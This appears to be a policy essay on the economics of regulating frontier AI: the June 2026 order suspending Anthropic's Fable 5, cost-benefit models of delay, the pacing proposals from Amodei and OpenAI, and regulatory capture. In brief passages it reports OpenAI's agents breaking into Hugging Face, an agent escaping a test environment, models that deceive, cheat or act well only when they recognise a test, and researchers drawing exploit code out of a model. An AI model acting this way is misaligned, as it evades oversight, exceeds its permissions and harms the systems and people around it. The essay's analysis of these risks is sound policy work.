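The American government has directly interrupted the sale of a frontier model at least once. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defending computer systems. The Commerce Department ordered the interruption three days later in a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

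The government did not publish the letter, which Anthropic says barred only foreign nationals. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off all users because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check their nationality in real time.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's likely legal basis. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department often does this for chip sales to specific Chinese buyers, but Just Security called an order covering all foreigners everywhere unprecedented. Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which ended the restrictions, supports this view of the legal basis. Cyber Security News (2026) quotes him as saying that a licence was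 "no longer required", even for a "deemed export", which means giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology.

The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. It admitted that the filter also blocks more of the harmless requests made during ordinary coding, so Fable 5 returned as a slightly less useful product. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic also agreed to a set of security commitments. The company's own list includes giving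 the government earlier access to important new models and computing power for its research.

Anthropic has given no figure for lost sales. In its prospectus, it warns of "material revenue losses" from events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats the June order separately in the prospectus, as something that could happen again and harm its reputation.

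In May Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year, or about $2.3 billion over the 18 days of the restrictions. It kept selling its older models, so it could have lost only part of that. If Fable 5 would have made up a tenth of its sales, and all those customers instead used the same amount of the older Opus model at half the price, Anthropic lost roughly $116 million. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, depending on how many customers would have switched to Fable 5 in its first weeks.

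FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared forecasts made before and after the order. The forecast for Anthropic's annual revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, but the chance that the company would go public by then fell from 88% to 78%, and the pessimistic estimate of its market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The pessimistic forecasts recovered about half to three-quarters of their losses after the government lifted the order. These are one forecaster's judgements, but later events fit them. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by mid-August, and the company priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than forecast.

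Other people also bore some of the burden. Organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems lost access to it for at least two weeks. Greenberg Traurig advised companies that used such models to consider whether they needed controls based on their users' nationality. *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) described European and Canadian leaders' alarm at how suddenly Washington could cut them off. Kahn noted that Britain later began to study how losing access to American models would affect its economy.

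The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the damage to America's reputation as a supplier is permanent. But he also argues, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and debate it afterwards, through a formal process that the developer can quickly challenge in court. It is too early to know whether the reputational damage will last. If foreign customers start choosing suppliers that Washington can't switch off, the order will cost American developers much more than 18 days of sales.

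The order did not restrict training, so it provides little evidence about whether precaution slows the growth of AI capability. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2. A million tokens (word fragments) of output cost $50 with Fable 5.1 and $40 with Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

### Why rapid progress does not settle the question

Frontier AI has grown rapidly since SB 53, a disclosure law, took effect, and the law has not driven investors away from frontier developers. Between the end of 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic's revenue rate grew more than sevenfold, and its prospectus lists roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power.

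But the boom does not prove that the law did no harm. Without SB 53, Anthropic's revenue rate might have reached $66 billion by August instead of $65 billion. That would be a large loss in dollars, but nobody could detect it in the figures, because demand for AI coding tools and the supply of chips affect the company far more than a safety report does, and both changed a great deal over the same months.

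Comparing release dates doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a developer releases a model every 60 days on average, with a standard deviation of 20 days. With ten intervals before the law and ten after it, the average would have to rise by about 18 days before a statistician could distinguish a real delay from chance. There is also no obvious comparison group. Every leading American developer wants to sell in California and is therefore subject to the law, while Chinese developers face different rules and a shortage of chips. Janßen and colleagues also lacked a clear comparison group when they studied GDPR.

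The same caution applies to bad news. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and an opponent of regulation could blame SB 53 or the Fable order with no better evidence. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the prospectus lists the risk that tighter Western rules could let competitors in less regulated countries move faster. That isn't a forecast either, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves if investors sue.

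An accident, rather than a precautionary law, caused one clear slowdown in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused parts of its training for two weeks, and Kahn reported in August that some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it added monitoring. A rule that prevents such accidents may therefore save time overall. If a testing rule delayed a developer by three days a year but had an even chance of preventing one two-week pause, the developer would gain four days on average. It is unknown whether any existing law prevents such accidents.

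GDPR's effects on app makers and young ventures are a poor guide to SB 53's effects on OpenAI or Google, because frontier developers can easily afford fixed costs. Those effects are a better guide to how a broad AI law would affect frontier developers' smaller customers. The findings on delay apply better to frontier developers themselves. Anthropic takes in about $178 million a day ($65 billion a year), so a rule that kept an important model off the market for Stern's 7.2 months could be very expensive.

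## The argument for acting before harm is proved

Even a long and expensive delay can be worthwhile if it prevents a disaster that nobody could repair afterwards. People who want to restrict frontier AI before anyone has proved that it causes mass harm usually rely on three premises:

1. Some of the possible harms are irreversible, so nobody can undo them or compensate the victims.
2. Competing developers take more risk than society as a whole would choose.
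3. Waiting brings information that helps people avoid the harm.

Someone can accept all three and still oppose a particular delay, because the benefits it postpones may outweigh the harm it prevents.

### Harm that nobody can undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can be right to hold back from a project that looks profitable on average if it can't be reversed and better information is on the way. They were thinking of decisions such as whether to build on unspoilt land.

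The same reasoning applies to a new AI model. Suppose a model is equally likely to bring a gain of $100 billion or a loss of $80 billion. Releasing it now yields $10 billion on average. Suppose also that waiting a year would reveal which case is true but reduce the gain by $10 billion. The developer would then release the model only if it was safe, for an average result of $45 billion. Waiting is much better, even though an immediate release is also profitable on average.

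If the developer can withdraw a bad model after only $5 billion of damage, releasing at once yields $47.5 billion on average, and waiting becomes a mistake.

The case for acting early is much stronger for AI harms that cannot be undone than for those a company can correct, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice. Deaths from an engineered virus are permanent, and a company cannot recall a model once someone has stolen and copied its weights (the numbers that training produces, which are enough to run it). Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) cites the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

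### Why competitors take too much risk

Two hypothetical developers would each earn $10 billion if both spent three months testing their new models. Skipping the tests costs a developer $2 billion on average in accidents, but wins it $4 billion of sales from a rival that does test. If the rival tests, a developer earns $12 billion by skipping the tests and $10 billion by running them. If the rival skips them, the developer earns $8 billion by skipping them too and only $6 billion by testing. Both therefore skip the tests and earn $8 billion each, although each would earn $10 billion if both tested. The accidents would also hurt outsiders, whose losses neither company counts.

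Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a contest of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They found that extra competitors could make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, the danger also grew when the teams knew more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners.

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a "race to the bottom" but thinks a good example can partly counteract it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, the AI commentator, replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He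 calls Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Adopting a technology while learning about it

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might be dangerous. Each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new one can cause a disaster. If it can, the disaster comes at an unpredictable time, and some of the sectors using the new technology by then cannot switch back.

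Each year without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe. If people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is dangerous, and a dangerous technology would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster each year, five years without a disaster should lower their estimate of the danger from 50% to about 25%.

A formula in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) gives the level of damage below which a sector should adopt the technology. Rearranged, it tells the sector to switch when

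$$\alpha Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output the sector gets now from using the new technology, which produces *αQ*<sub>N</sub>, instead of the old one, which produces *Q*<sub>O</sub>. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a dangerous technology causes a disaster, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is the lasting loss to a sector that cannot switch back, where *δ* measures the damage, *g*<sub>O</sub> and *g*<sub>N</sub> are the growth rates of the old and new technologies, and *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future.

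Suppose that switching would add 10 to a sector's yearly output, that being stuck would cost it 400 in total, and that *η* is one half. With the probabilities above, the expected loss starts at 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 400 = 20 a year, which is more than the gain from switching, so the sector should wait. After five years without harm, the expected loss has fallen to just under 10, and the sector should switch (leaving growth aside). Sectors with smaller potential losses should switch earlier. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that the best path is gradual, typically starting slowly and then speeding up.

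They also found that faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity. At a discount rate of 5%, damage that starts at $100 billion a year and grows by 2% a year has a total present cost of about $3.3 trillion. If it grows by 4% a year, the cost is $10 trillion, even though the extra output today is the same.

These results depend on the model's assumptions. If every sector can always switch back, *η* is zero and each should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive. If the damage does not grow with productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt faster. The basic model also assumes that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. If engineers learn mainly from releasing products, as Thierer believes, delaying use also delays learning, and some early use is worth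 the risk where mistakes are recoverable.

Companies in the model adopt AI too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but generally isn't enough. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, the economists prefer to combine a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans modeled two competing lines of research and found instead that liability after the harm often worked better than restrictions beforehand. That result is less reassuring when the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

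Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives hospitals and power grid operators a reason to adopt AI slowly. But the technology in the model keeps improving however quickly sectors adopt it, so the model is little help in judging whether developers should slow down training.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied human extinction, the most extreme irreversible harm, in *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, society decides how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone.

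Let *g* be the growth rate, *r* the yearly risk, and *v* the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year brings a gain worth *g* times consumption and an expected loss worth *r* times *v* times consumption, so society should continue as long as *v* is less than *g*/*r*, which is 10 in this example. Jones puts *v* at about 6 for Americans today, so they should start running the AI. But as people grow richer, they care less about extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. This raises *v*, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

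The stopping date depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal.

| Value of each doubling of consumption | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the doubling before | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Half as much as the doubling before | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

Reasonable people could hold either view of consumption, but those who hold one would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, and those who hold the other about one in twenty-three. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*r* falls to 5 and neither group should start at all.

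Medical progress can reverse the more cautious result. Jones found that people should accept far more risk if AI would also make them live longer, because lives are then at stake with or without AI. For example, halving a death rate of 1% a year would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Someone who cared only about the expected number of years would accept up to a 50% chance of immediate death to get that gain.

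In this model, society can run the AI or stop it, but cannot make it safer. Amodei disagrees. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies build and test their models, so he objects to treating AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, a delay is useful only to the extent that somebody uses the time to reduce the risk.

### When a delay pays

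A simple formula takes account of this. Delay pays when

$$p\times d\times L>b\times t$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model would cause a disaster, *d* is the chance that testing during the delay would catch the problem, *L* is the loss from a disaster, *b* is the model's yearly benefit and *t* is the delay in years. The left side is the average loss that testing prevents, and the right side is the benefit given up by waiting.

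Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of $1,000 billion, and testing would delay a benefit of $10 billion a year by half a year. The delay costs $5 billion. If the tests would catch 80% of disasters, they prevent an average loss of $800 billion times *p*, where *p* is the chance of disaster, so the delay is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.625%. If the tests would catch only 10%, *p* has to be above 5%. Two people who agree that the chance of disaster is 2% should therefore disagree about the delay if one thinks the tests would catch 80% of disasters and the other thinks they would catch 10%.

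The formula leaves out false alarms. If the tests wrongly fail 20% of safe models, and each mistake adds two years to the delay, the expected cost of testing rises from $5 billion to about $9 billion, and the threshold for *p* rises from 0.625% to about 1.1%. The formula also assumes that the developer can fix or abandon a model that fails, and that the yearly benefit is constant. If the benefit is growing, the delay costs more, because the larger benefits of later years also arrive late.

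The formula also doesn't determine when to stop delaying. *The go/no-go model is not meant to show*, a forum exchange about a similar model, points out that a model that recommends a delay this year may recommend the same delay next year. Good tests can solve this problem. If the chance of disaster starts at 10% and an AI model passes a test that catches 80% of disasters, the chance falls to about 2.2%. That is still above 0.625%, so a second, independent test is worthwhile. If the AI model passes that too, the chance is about 0.4% and the developer should release it. But if the second test would miss the same flaws as the first, passing it doesn't reduce the chance any further.

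The size of *L* matters most. If it were a thousand times larger, as someone worried about extinction might assume, a half-year delay would be worthwhile even if the chance of disaster were less than one in 100,000, a probability too small for anyone to estimate for AI.

### Testing before release

Safety rules sometimes slow AI development as a side effect, but the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have now proposed slowing it deliberately. Amodei began in June 2026 with a plan that mainly affects the release of models.

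Until then, he had preferred transparency laws such as SB 53, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real danger. By June, he thought the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made the risks clear enough for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration.

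Under this proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only if one of these risks was unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private bodies that the government licenses and inspects. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the proposal as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

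### Amodei's speed limit

A rule on release does not stop a developer from using an unreleased model to build the next one. By September, Amodei thought this was the more urgent danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His other reason for concern was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

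Amodei saw little sense in the calls for a pause in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Now that models can deceive and cheat, he thinks researchers could make them much safer with an extra year or two.

His plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which some bank supervisors also get. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR.

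The second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing in general. It rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". The speed limit would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one.

Anthropic has adopted only 14 days of this wait for itself. It may lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the postponement had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. This is some evidence that a delay can be useful, although it does not show how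 many of the problems were serious or whether staff would have found them anyway.

Gould and Bostock (2026) give the most detailed estimate of the waiting period's effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the forecast is roughly right, neither wait would achieve the delay of a year or two that Amodei wants.

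The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, raised the slower speed from 50 to 85 km/h. This criticism is fair if the aim is to gain years. A short wait could still let evaluators find a badly flawed model before it starts to shape its successor, but only if they can find the flaws in 14 days.

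### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI proposes limiting how capable models become, whereas Amodei's waiting period would limit how soon developers can use them. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged "extreme caution" and expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers could raise a limit as safety methods and human abilities improve, but would have to show adequate safeguards before exceeding it.

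They suggest measuring perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely words.

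Perplexity is a better measure of progress than computing power in one respect, because it also falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to train. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores even though they show competitors where the company stands. If Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right about races, sharing such figures without agreeing on a limit could make matters worse.

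Perplexity doesn't measure what models learn in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches them to write code, solve scientific problems and act as assistants. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures in reply to OpenAI's and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan also warned that a limit based on perplexity would be easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

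Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models with public weights, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best public models did overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. A cap might therefore only halve the speed of progress. It could slow the leading companies even less, because they would move their researchers and computers to whatever the cap did not cover.

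Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Until they do, nobody can calculate how much the proposal would slow development. Some critics, including Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also object to developers designing these schemes at all.

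### Rivals who do not join

A developer that slows down alone prevents only the disasters that its own models would have caused. If five developers each account for a fifth of the risk and one delays for half a year, the worked example's threshold for the total risk rises from 0.625% to about 3.1%. It could be higher if customers moved to a less careful rival. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment.

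A law could bind every developer in the United States but not those in China. Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months. If a 60-day waiting period set American companies back by four months and China did not copy it, the delay would use up roughly half to two-thirds of that lead. Amodei answers that the United States has room for reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways, chiefly by tightening export controls on chips. His plan therefore depends on controls that the Trump administration has loosened before. The objection is much weaker against the 14-day version, which would also achieve much less.

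### Poor tests and later jumps

Delay does little good if nobody knows what to test for. Some models already show signs of recognizing tests, and a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would lower *d*. An agency could then impose the full burden of licensing and still catch few of the dangerous models. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on the choice between regulating too early and too late, recommends that governments build up their ability to govern AI now, however serious the risks turn out to be. Better tests and trained inspectors would make any later delay more useful without holding anyone up in the meantime.

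Some delays could also make a later jump in capability larger. Suppose the computing power available for training triples every year. If developers stopped training larger models for two years while chipmakers kept working, the first new model could use nine times as much computing power as the last, and safety researchers would have had no intermediate model to study. On the same assumption, Anthropic's six-week postponement would allow an increase of only about 13%. A waiting period carries less of this risk than a halt because it lets developers keep training and studying new models.

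### Benefits that arrive late

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares deciding when to develop superintelligence to deciding when to have heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation avoids a high immediate risk but faces a smaller one every day. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon may soon arrive, though the patient might die first.

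About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a third of those deaths, about 7 million more people would die if it were delayed by 126 days. Counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive, the delay would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. A two-year delay would have to lower it by about 0.5 points. These reductions are small compared with the risk AI researchers fear, but large compared with the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38%. The two-year delay would have to remove more risk than the superforecasters think exists.

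The calculation counts all lives equally, although many of those who die each year are old and might gain fewer years from a cure. It also assumes that cures reach patients as soon as AI finds them. Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory process, and he wants regulators to accept computer simulations in place of some slow experiments. If such reforms saved even one year, patients would get the drugs sooner than under today's rules, even with a four-month delay to AI. They would still wait longer than if the reforms were made without the delay.

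The economic cost is harder to estimate because it depends on which activity slows down. A company that trains its next model six weeks late can still sell its current one. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its delay, which is weak evidence that investors did not expect serious damage.

### Antitrust law

American law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a promise by several AI companies to slow the development of their products could count as such an agreement. A safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that Congress, not the society, had to decide whether competition was bad for the public.

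Pachocki's version is meant to reduce this problem by having each developer adopt the common limits individually. That is safer than signing a contract, but courts can infer an agreement from companies' communications and parallel actions. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Congress could avoid the waiver Sacks objected to by requiring every frontier developer to observe the same waiting period, because obeying a statute is not conspiracy.

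## Regulatory capture and developers who ask to be regulated

A compulsory waiting period for every frontier developer would solve the companies' antitrust problem, but it would also spare them some of the competition that antitrust law protects. Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture draws on the suspicion that regulation can benefit the companies it covers, which economists have studied since the 1970s.

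### What an industry can gain from regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly serves the industry's interests rather than the public's.

An industry may want subsidies, fixed prices or measures against substitute products. Stigler thought that an industry with the political power to do so would try above all to keep out new competitors. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, whereas a limit on entry protects existing companies. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

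Stigler also studied the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from railways. He expected stricter limits in states where rail journeys were short, because trucks competed best over short distances, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks. The data fitted both expectations. But states with better roads also had looser limits, as would happen if officials simply wanted to protect the roads. Together, the three factors explained about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

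Voters could in principle stop such favours. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, explains why they seldom do, with an argument Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $10 each and brings five companies $100 million each. The public loses twice as much as the companies gain, but nobody will spend a week fighting the rule to save $10, while each company can afford a team of lobbyists.

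Another ProMarket article says Stigler "overclaims". Stigler did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and he noticed that small companies often do better in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. SB 53's lighter duties for smaller companies fit this pattern better than they fit a deliberate effort to hurt start-ups.

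The economist Sam Peltzman, who had measured the effects of the 1962 drug law, later offered a less absolute version of Stigler's theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he pointed out that a rule can make people safer and still favour large companies. Established drug makers can afford the approval process more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell up.

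### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how an industry can get such rules past the public. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Lee points out in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to win the ban without the Baptists' moral case.

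Yandle wrote that industries want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2025). A carefully written rule can give them this protection while appearing to serve only the public. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), he called this theory "perhaps novel but crude".

Sacks casts safety campaigners as the Baptists and Anthropic as the bootlegger. But the opponents of AI rules form the same kind of coalition. Some sincerely want faster cures for disease, and others have invested in companies that would rather not pay for audits. Neither side's argument is wrong just because somebody profits from it. A ban on Sunday alcohol sales might reduce drunkenness even if it also enriches bootleggers.

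### When a rule that suits a company is capture

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's 2013 warning that a rule's matching one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which draws partly on Carpenter's work, counts a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. Under this definition, a bad law that legislators wrote without any help from companies is not capture, and neither is a good law that companies lobbied for.

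Companies can have a selfish reason to want a good law. The two hypothetical developers who skipped safety tests would each gain $2 billion from a law that forced both to test, and the public would suffer fewer accidents.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found something similar in a model with two kinds of company: those that create general-purpose AI and those that adapt it for particular uses. Compared with no regulation, suitable safety standards for both kinds made products safer and improved their performance, because each company could rely on the other to do its share. But a weak standard that applied only to the companies adapting the AI could make products less safe than no regulation. This matters because some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that developers would lobby to move legal duties from themselves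 to their business customers.

The hardest part of proving capture is agreeing on the public interest. The same experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including innovation, legal certainty and preventing harm. Someone who cares most about innovation could see a licensing law as capture when someone else considers it overdue.

### Rules made too heavy and rules made too weak

The airlines Stigler described benefited from strict rules that kept out rivals. Companies can also capture policy by weakening or preventing rules, which spares established companies the cost of complying. Critics often publicly accuse AI developers of capturing policy through strict rules, but the experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried more about weak ones.

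Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, research and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that legal barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The other thought developers had no reason to seek such barriers until they found a way to make money.

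The first reason still applies to a law like SB 53, because training costs exclude far more newcomers than a $1 million compliance cost does. It applies less well to a licence that takes months to obtain. The second reason is now out of date, as Anthropic's revenue shows.

Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, but the United States had little AI policy in early 2024.

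Some writers conclude that legislators should avoid writing new rules for AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape any such rules, partly because regulators know less than the companies do. He would rather rely on general law, such as negligence, which courts can adapt case by case. This approach would deny incumbents rules tailored to keep out rivals. But a company that wanted to avoid safety duties would welcome the same advice, so legislators cannot decide how much to regulate based on the fear of capture alone.

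In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a central government regulator would not be the best choice, for practical and political reasons. Ball would instead let developers choose to be certified by private bodies that the government authorises. Developers who opted in would get protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

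Certifiers competing for developers' business might do so by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Ball includes safeguards against this, but if they are inadequate, a lenient certifier would leave victims with neither a proper inspection nor a right to sue.

### Influence through information and expertise

A regulator can also end up serving an industry because it relies on that industry for knowledge. The channels of influence that came up most often in Wei and colleagues' interviews mainly involve information rather than money.

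| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer attention towards some problems or solutions and away from others | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials, meet them privately and testify at hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund or promote research that may influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Choose which facts to release and which to withhold | 9 |

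The interviewer had shown interviewees a list of possible channels, and the numbers show how many interviewees treated each as important, not how often a channel changed a law. One interviewee explained that companies can support academics who already agree with them "rather than paying them to change their view". Even if every researcher involved were honest, officials would still hear more often from those whose opinions suit the industry.

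Birhane, Angius and colleagues analysed 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) and identified 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms. They found that the claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. They urge the public to treat capture as "an emergency", but acknowledge that they did not measure how much of it occurs. Their count includes companies' contentious readings of privacy and copyright law, which a company might adopt without influencing any regulator.

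Safety research can give companies influence over regulation. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises but too new to support binding law. For example, in his 2024 response to SB 1047, Amodei said that the "nascency" of the science was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had called the science of evaluating AI risks "nascent" in 2023. Companies then help fund the research that is supposed to make the tests mature, which gives them some influence over when the tests are considered ready.

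Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless. The two positions are partly compatible, because a company can revise a flawed test next month, while a legislature might take years. That is a reason to write a flexible law or let an agency update the tests, but not to go without a law. A company that says "not yet" to a law should be able to say what would change its mind. Amodei was asking for compulsory tests by June 2026, so he did not use the argument as a permanent excuse.

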